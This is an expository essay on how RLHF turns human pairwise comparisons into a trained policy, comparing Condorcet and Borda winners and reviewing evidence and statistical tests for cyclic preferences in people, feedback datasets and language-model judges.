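# Notions of preference beyond Condorcet and Borda winners in learning from human feedback

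## Pairwise comparisons and the Condorcet and Borda winners

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers of language models rely on it for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a reply. Most of the judgements are comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that people can often do this even when they couldn't write a good response themselves.

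A set of pairwise comparisons does not by itself determine a best response, because people disagree and majority preferences can be cyclic even when each person's preferences are transitive. Voting theorists have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century. Two of their solutions, the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, are also the usual starting points in machine learning, where both have problems.

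### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical comparison. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The labeler picks the first, and the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

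Researchers collect comparisons in different ways. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which gave the method its standard form, the overseer watched two short clips of behaviour and could prefer one, call them equal or decline to compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and dropped the pairs that the overseer declined to compare. The labelers for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) chose the best of four responses, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Those for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, ranked between four and nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. In some interfaces, labelers also rate how much better the winner is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early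 work on Anthropic's Claude, and adds that almost everyone then reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which gives strong and weak preferences the same label in training.

Training proceeds in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. To fit it they need an assumption about how scores produce labels, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. Each response has a positive strength s, and a judge prefers it to a rival of strength s' with probability s/(s + s'). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length introduction, also has the more common version, in which the strength is the exponential of an unbounded score r:

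p(y≻y') = exp r(y) / [exp r(y) + exp r(y')] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))]

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two ratings. One can derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each score with an independent random error, drawn from the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), and picks the option with the larger total.

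Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the data cannot determine the scale's zero point.

In the second stage reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The aim is a high average score, with a charge for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy π and the reference π₀, where the sum runs over responses y:

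KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference model would seldom produce. Training maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalises drift more heavily. InstructGPT's training applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

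Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their scores differ by one point. With β = 1, the trained policy picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and with β = 0.2, more than 99% of the time. When the penalty is small, the policy's output therefore depends almost entirely on which response gets the top score.

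### Separating the choice model from the target

The preference function p(y≻y') is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this quantity instead of on scores. By definition, p(y≻y') and p(y'≻y) sum to one, and a response has probability one half against itself. For a finite list of responses, these probabilities form a preference matrix with a row for each response and a column for each opponent. With enough labels, one can estimate an entry as the share of comparisons between the two responses that the row response won.

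An entry of 0.5 in the matrix may mean that every annotator finds the two responses about equally good, or that half strongly prefer the first and half strongly prefer the second. The comparison labels can't be used to distinguish these cases unless the dataset records which annotator gave each label.

A choice model describes how preference labels arise. Bradley–Terry is one example. Another is a population in which each person ranks all the responses and answers every comparison from that ranking, so that p(y≻y') is the share of people who rank y above y'. A target is a rule for what a trained policy should aim at, given the preference function p. Choice models and targets are often confused, and standard training hides the difference because it uses the Bradley–Terry score both to explain the labels and as the quantity to maximise.

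*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) divides the field of dueling bandits along similar lines. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. In one branch of this work, the options have a true ranking or true utilities, and the comparisons are noisy evidence about them. In the other, the matrix itself is the ground truth, as with the odds of one sports team beating another, and whoever poses the problem must also specify the rule that turns the matrix into a ranking.

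Comparison data can refute a choice model but not a target, although they can show that the target does not exist or that alternative targets would lead to the same response.

### Computing the two winners

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response with probability above one half. A Borda winner is a response with the highest average probability of beating the others, which equals its probability of beating a randomly chosen one.

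The Condorcet and Borda winners can differ with as few as five voters and three options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours from best to worst. Two of them choose the order red, green, blue, and the other three choose blue, red, green. Each cell below counts the voters who prefer the row colour to the column colour.

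| | Red | Green | Blue | Head-to-head votes | Borda average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 | 0.6 |

Blue beats red by three votes to two and beats green by three votes to two, so blue is the Condorcet winner. Red collects seven head-to-head votes against blue's six, so red is the Borda winner. (The textbook Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives the same totals of 7, 6 and 2.)

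If green is removed, only the comparison between red and blue remains. Blue wins it, so blue is then both the Condorcet and the Borda winner. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, yet the Borda choice between them depends on whether green, which was never going to win, is an option. This matters for RLHF because a Bradley–Terry reward model in effect picks the Borda winner, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues note, citing an earlier theorem.

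### A cyclic majority from consistent people

The second example has no Condorcet winner. In a population of annotators, 40% rank A≻B≻C, 35% rank B≻C≻A, and 25% rank C≻A≻B. The first and third groups, 65% of annotators, prefer A to B. The first and second groups, 75%, prefer B to C. The second and third groups, 60%, prefer C to A.

| p(row ≻ column) | A | B | C | Borda average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
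| A | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.425 |

A majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, even when every person has a consistent ranking. The cycle arises because a different group of people makes up each majority, and no one belongs to all three. We therefore can't infer from cycles in pooled data alone whether individual people are irrational.

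Whichever single response a policy always gives, at least 60% of annotators prefer a particular alternative. A policy that randomises can do better, which is the idea behind the von Neumann winner. B is still the Borda winner because of its large margin over C. But 65% of annotators prefer A to B, so a developer who ships B should expect it to lose a direct test against A.

The Borda rule can also fail to pick a single winner. In the smallest case, three people each hold a different one of the cycle's three rankings. Every option then gets three head-to-head votes, so the Borda scores tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that standard training would probably still favour one option, because randomness in training leaves some response with a slightly higher reward.

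### Stochastic transitivity

How much the Condorcet and Borda winners can differ depends on how transitive the preference function is. For any three responses with p(a≻b) and p(b≻c) both at least 1/2, weak stochastic transitivity requires p(a≻c) to be at least 1/2. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(a≻c) to be at least as large as the larger of p(a≻b) and p(b≻c). Roughly, the weak form excludes majority cycles like the one above, and the strong form adds that a better response does at least as well as a worse one against any third response.

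The three-group example violates even the weak form, since p(A≻B) = 0.65 and p(B≻C) = 0.75 but p(A≻C) = 0.40. The five voters' preferences satisfy the weak form, with the order blue, red, green, but violate the strong form. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and red beats green with probability 1, so the strong form requires blue to beat green with probability 1, but the actual probability is 0.6.

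That failure lets red overtake blue. Under the strong form, a Condorcet winner is always a Borda winner too. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) proves this in a few lines. Let a be the Condorcet winner, b any other response, and j any third response.

- If p(b≻j) ≥ 1/2, then p(a≻b) > 1/2 and strong transitivity together give p(a≻j) ≥ p(b≻j).
- If p(b≻j) < 1/2, then p(a≻j) > 1/2 > p(b≻j), because a beats everything.
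- In their direct comparison, p(a≻b) > 1/2 > p(b≻a).

So a does at least as well as b against every third response, and better in the direct match. Its average must be higher.

Bradley–Terry satisfies the strong form. If a outscores b and b outscores c, then a's lead over c is the sum of the two smaller leads, and a bigger lead means a bigger probability. When the model is right, the response with the top score is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. Bradley–Terry is a much stronger assumption than transitivity, because it also fixes the size of every long-range preference by multiplying the odds along a chain. Given p(A≻B) = 0.65 and p(B≻C) = 0.75, it predicts a p(A≻C) of about 0.85, but the value for the three groups is 0.40.

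### The practical case for each winner

The main argument for the Condorcet winner is that, whichever alternative someone proposes, most annotators would vote to keep the winner. It also does not change when a developer adds or removes responses that lose to it. A company that judges a new model by its win rate against one specific rival already measures something close to this majority preference.

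The first complaint about the Condorcet winner is that it may not exist. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, found none in a preference matrix that they built from a Microsoft dataset on ranking web search results. The second complaint is that it is fragile. They give the example of a T-shirt design contest in which design c beats every other design with probability 0.51, while design b beats every design except c with certainty. Design c is the Condorcet winner, but with ten designs its Borda average is 0.51 and b's is about 0.94, and Jamieson and colleagues think that b should clearly win. It also takes roughly 10,000 comparisons of a single pair to separate 0.51 from an even split by two standard errors. With fewer, sampling noise can easily hide the fact that c is the Condorcet winner.

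They also objected that searching for a Condorcet winner was inefficient, since the best bounds known in 2015 grew at least with the square of the number of options. Later work weakened that objection. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list MergeRUCB, an algorithm whose total loss from trying inferior options grows only in proportion to the total number of options, under some conditions on the number of hopeless options.

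A Borda winner always exists, ties aside, and small errors in single entries of the matrix mostly average out. It is also simple to look for, because comparing a response with a randomly chosen opponent gives a noisy reading of its Borda score, so any algorithm for finding the option with the highest average reward will work. These advantages don't help when the top two Borda scores are close, as in the three-group example. Borda is also not always the easier target. Akash and colleagues study the harder case in which preferences may shift from round to round. Over T rounds, the unavoidable loss grows like T to the power 2/3 for Borda, against the square root of T for Condorcet when one response stays the Condorcet winner throughout. For a million rounds, that is about 10,000 against 1,000, leaving out constants and the number of options, although the two losses are in different units. Akash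 and colleagues still consider Borda the more robust benchmark for general problems because cycles occur.

The serious objection to Borda is that its result depends on the other options. Whether red's victory over blue was a mistake depends on what green represents. If green is a real alternative, it matters that two of the five voters prefer green to blue and that nobody ranks red last. If green is filler, red beat blue only because green happened to be included.

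Feedback datasets look more like the second case. No one can compare all possible responses to a prompt, so the opponents are whichever responses the developers sampled. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) drew them from the current policy, the initial policy, the original human-written summaries and several baselines. Sampling opponents differently can produce a different winner from the same annotators. Suppose each response in the three-group example faces a random opponent, with a match against itself counting as one half. If A, B and C are equally common among the opponents, B comes first. If 60% of the opponents are B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, A leads with 0.57 to B's 0.52. If 80% are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, C wins, despite having the lowest score in the original table.

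## Whether individual people choose in cycles

The cycle in the three-group example comes from pooling people who are each consistent. A single person can also pick A over B, B over C and C over A, for three possible reasons. The person may have a fixed ranking but make mistakes. The ranking may change from one occasion to the next. Or the preference may itself be cyclic, so that no ranking describes the person at any moment.

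People with cyclic preferences are hard to tell apart from people whose rankings change from day to day. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a professor who meets a student on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The student offers her two of three venues each time, and she always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. From closest to farthest, the venues are A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. Over the term she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Someone who has a cyclic preference but chooses against it a third of the time would produce the same frequencies.

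### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences in individuals is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). His main experiment used five gambles in which bigger prizes were less likely. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, in steps of 1/24 and $1.40. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. Each compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times and had to pick one gamble every time, with decoy questions in between to stop them remembering earlier answers. Tversky took a person to prefer the gamble in each pair that they chose more than half the time. He reported that some people's majority choices formed cycles, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

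Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that cited this result as evidence against transitivity or against rational choice models generally. Most overlooked a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, who found that only one of the violations was statistically significant under the correct test.

Regenwetter and colleagues also think that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong condition to test. The professor violates it, although she has a consistent ranking every time she chooses. Taking majorities over one person's choices can create a cycle in the same way as taking majorities over a group. They assume instead that a person has some probability of holding each possible ranking, and answers each question from the ranking they hold at that moment. Then p(a≻b), read here as one person's choice probability, is the total probability of the rankings that put a above b. For any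 three options, it follows that

p(a≻b) + p(b≻c) − p(a≻c) ≤ 1

To see why, take a single ranking, where each term is either 1 or 0. If a is above b and b is above c, then a must be above c, and the total is 1. Otherwise at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the total is at most 1. The probabilities are averages over rankings, so their total is also at most 1.

This condition is the triangle inequality. With up to five options and forced choices, it is also sufficient, so if every triple satisfies it, some mix of rankings reproduces the choice probabilities exactly.

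The three-group example is cyclic, but it passes because it was built from rankings: 0.65 + 0.75 − 0.40 = 1.00. The sum equals the limit because each of the three rankings contains two of the three preferences in the cycle. If p(C≻A) rose from 0.60 to 0.65 and nothing else changed, no population of consistent rankers could produce the matrix.

A person's choices can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. Suppose someone picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices are transitive, but 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.70 = 1.10, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1. A person who switched between rankings and had the same first two rates would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

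When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six had choice proportions outside the limits. Only one of these violations was significant at the 5% level, although another had a p-value that rounds to 0.05. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, and added a set of cash gambles with equal expected values and a set with gift certificates as prizes. Of the resulting 54 data sets, two violated the inequality significantly, both from the same student, which is no more than the two or three expected by chance.

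They also checked 107 data sets that pool many people's answers. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is again about what chance would produce. Pooled data reveal little about individuals, though, because a group of people with different fixed rankings would also pass the test. Among earlier studies with many choices per individual and no screening, they found no significant violations in a study of five people but four in a study of twelve grey jays.

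### What the triangle inequality can miss

The triangle inequality tests whether a mix of rankings, applied without mistakes, could have produced the choice frequencies. This differs slightly from testing whether preferences are transitive, so the inequality can fail when preferences are transitive and hold when they are not.

*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives an example in which choice proportions hide cycles. A third of people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank X above Y above Z. The two cycles cancel out, so X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z with probability 2/3 each. The data pass every transitivity test that uses only these proportions, even though two-thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

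*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives an example of a false alarm. A person always prefers x to y, y to z, and x to z, but chooses wrongly 5% of the time on each of the first two pairs and 25% of the time on the third. The sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above 1 and so fails the test even though the person's preferences are transitive.

The results of Regenwetter and colleagues count against strong, reliable cycles in most of their participants, but their test could have missed noisy ones. To check the test's power, they simulated 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that break the inequality, and the test caught 76.6% of them. These simulations didn't cover people with cyclic preferences who make so many mistakes that their choice probabilities satisfy the inequality.

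### Lotteries built to induce cycles

Another possibility is that Tversky's gambles were poor bait. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries specifically to produce cycles. In their most successful triple, each lottery has three equally likely outcomes:

| Lottery | Outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
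| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

If the lotteries are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

A hundred students at the University of Warwick made every pairwise choice in eleven such triples. They did this twice, and in between they ranked the three lotteries in each triple. One choice per student counted for real money. The choices formed a cycle 26.5% of the time on average, excluding a control triple where the figure was 6%. Across the other triples, the rate ranged from 18% to 59%. The 59% came from the lotteries in the table, where 85 of the 100 students chose in a cycle at least once. Most of these cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one that inspired the design, with people preferring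 Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z.

Mistakes and changing rankings can both produce cycles. Butler and Pogrebna calculate that mistakes could do so at most 25% of the time, but they assume people make fewer mistakes on options that are further apart in their ranking. Without that assumption, someone who never errs on X against Y or Y against Z, but flips a coin on X against Z, will choose in a cycle half the time. A person who draws a new ranking for each choice, like the professor, can produce a given cycle at most 8/27 of the time (about 30%), or a third of the time if the reverse cycle also counts. The 59% exceeds all of these limits, but the average of 26.5% is below the limit for changing rankings.

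Repeating the choices gives a sharper check. If every student drew a fresh ranking for each choice, we'd expect at most about 9 in 100 to show the same cycle both times, since (8/27)² ≈ 0.088. In the triple from the table, 26 did. In two other triples, 17 and 12 did, and the 12 could easily be due to chance.

Birnbaum reanalysed the data with a true-and-error model. It assumes that each person has one true pattern of preferences over the three pairs, which may be a ranking or a cycle, and that each pair has its own error rate. The error rates can be estimated because every question was asked twice. If people err on a question with probability e, independently each time, they change their answer with probability 2e(1 − e). So if 18% of people change their answer, the error rate is 10%. Birnbaum then estimated the mix of true patterns and the error rates that best fit the answers from both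 rounds.

Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the eleven triples, with estimated shares of 51%, 34% and 38% of participants (the 95% confidence intervals had lower ends of 40%, 19% and 24%). Across all eleven triples, the more common cycle had an average estimated share of 18%. He calls the violations small but systematic, and notes that they are more frequent than in earlier studies of similar choices. He found little sign of the cycle that comes from picking the option more likely to win. The observed cycles fit better with regret theory, in which people compare outcomes across options and give large differences extra weight.

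The model fits badly for the strongest case, the triple with the 51% estimate. It implies that a pattern should be about equally common in both rounds, but 59 students showed the main cycle in the first round and only 39 in the second. The ranking task between the rounds may have changed some preferences. The other two triples don't have this problem, so I would put more weight on them than on the 51% estimate.

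### Using response times

People take longer over close decisions and make more mistakes on them, so choices that go against a person's preference should tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to separate preferences from noise. They assume that a person's strength of preference for x over y varies randomly from trial to trial around a fixed average, and that a stronger preference at the moment of choice gives a faster answer. They then prove that the person prefers x to y on average if, for every time limit t, the person chooses x within t at least as often as y.

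The averages can form a cycle, but changing rankings can't cause one. If someone's utilities vary between occasions, the average lead of x over z still equals the average lead of x over y plus that of y over z, so if x leads y and y leads z on average, x also leads z.

Two participants who chose among gambles, such as a 29% chance of $500 and a 32% chance of $475, show how the method works. One had a majority cycle with choice shares of 55%, 80% and 60%, but response times on the last pair did not meet the condition, so the cycle could be noise. The other had a cycle with shares of 65%, 90% and 60%, and response times met the condition on all three pairs, so the cycle counts as genuine under this method.

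Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing data sets, one with 60 people who made 960 choices each and one with 30 people who made 200 each. They could determine every preference in 21% of the potential cycles in the larger data set and 54% in the smaller. Of those, an average of 19% per person were cyclic in the larger data set and 14% in the smaller. The share varied a lot between people, ranging from zero to 50% in the smaller data set, with a median of 9%.

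*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* claims that its approach "settles the debate", which seems too strong. The theorem assumes that choice frequencies and response-time distributions are known exactly, but each pair in the smaller data set had only 20 trials. The 60% in the second participant's cycle is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Some of the cycles may therefore be sampling error. As of December 2025, Lancaster University's repository listed the paper as an unrefereed working paper.

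### From gambles to judgments of text

Some people almost certainly have cyclic preferences over some gambles. The rate depends heavily on the gambles. The same students chose in cycles 6% of the time with one triple of gambles and 59% of the time with another. We therefore can't apply a single rate to people comparing chatbot responses, and none of these experiments tested judgments of text.

There is some reason to expect cycles there too, because responses, like gambles, involve trade-offs between several qualities. In the most frequent cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found, people repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize. Similarly, if each draft in a series adds a useful detail but also another sentence, a labeler might prefer every draft to the one before it and still prefer the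 short first draft to the long last one.

But each gamble is described by a prize and a chance of winning it, which makes it easy to compare prize with prize and chance with chance. A labeler may instead form an overall impression of each response and rank the responses by it. The experimenters also chose gambles that were close in value, whereas some pairs of responses have an obvious winner.

Ordinary feedback data can't easily show whether individuals choose in cycles, because all of the methods above except the pooled tests need the same person to judge the same pairs more than once. Labelers who rank several responses at a time, as InstructGPT's did, can't express a cycle, and their rankings may differ from the choices they would make in pairs. In Butler and Pogrebna's most cyclic triple, participants chose Z over Y in 129 of 200 direct choices, but in 97 of those 129 cases they put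 Y above Z when ranking all three.

Pooled labels give some information about individual cycles. The triangle inequality is equivalent to p(A≻B) + p(B≻C) + p(C≻A) ≤ 2. Leaving mistakes aside, this sum is the average of the annotators' individual sums, which are at most 2 for a person with a ranking and 3 for a person with the cycle A≻B≻C≻A. If 18% of annotators had this cycle, the pooled sum could be at most 2.18. A pooled sum of 2.05 would mean that at least 5% of them had it. A pooled sum below 2 would be compatible with every annotator having a consistent ranking, even if the majority preferences formed a cycle.

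## What feedback datasets show about transitivity

To find a majority cycle in feedback data, we need three responses to the same prompt and enough labels on each pair to tell which response most annotators prefer. Few datasets have this. A typical record contains two responses and one label. Rankings can reveal a cycle only if several people ranked the same responses.

Some datasets derive their labels in a way that rules out cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. More than 90% of them come from a Stanford dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange threads, where an answer counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher vote score. Each answer has only one score, so these preferences can't form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

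### How many labels it takes to find a cycle

With one label per pair, a single triple of responses provides almost no evidence about whether a population's preferences are transitive, because cyclic and transitive populations produce cyclic labels at similar rates. Suppose three different people each judge one of the three pairs. If they choose at random, their labels form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. The rate is 33% in the three-group example, where the population's preferences are cyclic (0.65 × 0.75 × 0.60 for one direction plus 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.40 for the other). It is 22% in a transitive population that fits the Bradley–Terry model, with p(A≻B) = p(B≻C) = 0.60 and therefore p(A≻C) = 0.69.

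Pooling many prompts helps a little. If three independent annotators judge the pairs, the rate of cycles is at most 25% under strong stochastic transitivity and always above 25% when the majority preference is cyclic. An average above 25% would therefore show that some prompts violate strong stochastic transitivity. But a lower average is only weak evidence that none do, since prompts with a clear winner pull it down. If 10% of prompts resembled the three-group example and the rest resembled the Bradley–Terry population above, the average would be 23%.

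Finding a cycle in a particular triple takes repeated labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one response to another. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split, the number of independent labels must be about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 150

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a 55% preference, the number rises to about 620.

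A cycle consists of three such preferences, and detecting it requires all three tests to succeed. With 150 labels per pair, the chance of that is 0.8³, or about 51%. Raising it to 80% takes about 240 labels per pair, or more than 700 for one triple of responses to one prompt.

### Testing the Bradley–Terry model

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a test of whether a set of comparisons could have come from a Bradley–Terry model. The test is based on a random walk over the items. At each step, the walk picks an opponent for the current item at random and moves to the opponent if the opponent wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each item's long-run share of the visits is proportional to its strength, so if items i and j get shares π_i and π_j, then p(i≻j) must equal π_i/(π_i + π_j). The test estimates the shares from the data and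 adds up the squared deviations from this rule, giving more weight to pairs with larger shares.

An unbiased estimate of a squared probability requires at least two comparisons of the same pair, so the test ignores pairs compared only once. In most feedback datasets, that would leave few or no pairs to test.

"Minimax" refers to performance in the hardest cases. When every pair gets k comparisons, the smallest deviation that any test can reliably detect among n items shrinks like 1/√(nk), and the test by Makur and Singh achieves this rate. Large tournaments therefore need few comparisons per pair. This advantage is small for feedback data, because each prompt has only a handful of responses and annotators never compare responses to different prompts. The method is better suited to leaderboards, where the items are chatbots.

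Makur and Singh use a property of loops to decide how large a deviation must be to count as significant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" are exactly as likely as the same three results reversed. They can therefore reverse loops in the data and see how much the statistic varies by chance. In the three-group example, the two loops have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.035, so the property does not hold.

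Makur and Singh applied the test to sports results. It rejected the Bradley–Terry model for eight cricket teams over most of the periods they examined, which they attribute partly to home advantage. For fifteen American football teams, the model fitted well over short periods but not over long ones, probably because the teams' skill changed. Feedback data could fail the test for similar reasons, for example if labelers favour whichever response comes first or if the labeling guidelines change. Rejecting the Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't show that the preferences contain cycles.

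### Testing for transitivity directly

Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis and look for evidence against it. Failing to reject it may only mean that there were too few labels. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes as its null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting it is evidence for transitivity.

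Suppose 100 annotators judge each pair in a triple, and 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. This order would become a cycle if the true majority between A and C went the other way, or if the majorities on both of the other pairs did. The test measures how strongly the data count against each possibility. A pair that would have to reverse contributes

2n [p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p))]

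where n is the number of labels, p is the observed share and log is the natural logarithm. This is 4.03 for a 60% share and 100 labels. Reversing only the A–C pair is the easier way to get a cycle, so the test statistic is 4.03, just below the 4.23 required at the 5% level. With 110 labels per pair and the same shares, it would be 4.43, and the test would conclude that the preferences are transitive. In the three-group example the observed majorities would usually already form a cycle, which makes the statistic zero.

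With more than three responses, the test uses the smallest value over all triples, so one doubtful triple is enough to keep it from declaring transitivity. Toyoda proves that the risk of wrongly declaring transitivity doesn't grow with the number of responses, but more responses require more labels. Fifteen responses form 105 pairs, so even 100 labels per pair, the fewest in Toyoda's simulations, add up to 10,500 labels for a single prompt.

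In the simulations, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5% even when two pairs were exact ties. An earlier test, which assumes that every preference differs from 50% by a fixed margin, produced false positives too often in that case. But the earlier test was generally better at detecting transitivity when all preferences were 55%.

Toyoda assumes the same number of labels on every pair and leaves sparse data for future work, so the test isn't yet suitable for ordinary feedback datasets. Passing the test would also support only weak stochastic transitivity, not the Bradley–Terry model.

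### Cycles among model judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare responses, and models are cheap enough that they can judge every pair. Jahan and colleagues measured how often each of three models made cyclic choices when judging long answers to questions. They asked each model to make every comparison three times and took the majority choice.

| Model judge | Cycles among testable triples | Implied share of all triples | Change in accuracy after swapping answers |
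|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1.6% | +0.5 points |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 4.4% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | 5.7% | −2.0 points |

A triple is testable here only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B wins both of its comparisons, the third choice can't complete a cycle. This makes the rates higher than they would be over all triples. A judge that tossed coins would score 50% on this measure but produce cycles in only 25% of all triples. The "implied share" column converts the rates to shares of all triples, assuming that the rates leave out untestable triples and that the answers came in random order. Under those assumptions, every cyclic triple is testable but only one in three transitive triples is.

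Some of these cycles may come from the order in which the answers were shown. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle when given the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A. The two models with more cycles also lost more accuracy, measured as agreement with human labels, when Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers. Three models are too few to establish a link, though, and accuracy can change little even when many individual choices reverse, because the reversals can cancel out.

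Arbitrary choices between equally good responses are another likely cause. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four Llama and Qwen models pairs of responses that both followed every instruction in the prompt. The models gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when comparing them directly. On another set of prompts, rewriting the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering reversed the models' choice in about 35% of cases with direct comparison and 9% with separate scores.

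All of these judges are now old models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) found that more capable models chose in cycles less often when picking tasks, and the same may be true when they judge text. In any case, one model's choices are more like one person's than a population's, so we can't infer from these rates how often human majorities form cycles.

### A theorem about how common cycles are

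Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that majority cycles are almost certain once there are enough responses. They require a reward model only to score the majority's preferred response higher, not to match the exact preference probabilities. They show that, ties aside, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no majority cycle.

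Looking for cycles of three is enough, because every longer cycle contains one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. Otherwise A beats C, and A, C and D form a cycle.

The theorem assumes at least three labelers, each of whom ranks n responses at random. The probability of at least one majority cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

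With three labelers and all rankings equally likely, any given triple of responses has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic. If we divide the responses into triples that don't overlap, their chances of being cyclic are independent, and the chance of finding at least one cycle among them is about 16% with 9 responses, 85% with 100 and 99.7% with 300. These figures are lower bounds because they ignore all the other triples.

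Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and better responses have larger weights. A labeler picks a top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, until all are ranked. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, so that every response has a non-negligible chance of being ranked above any other.

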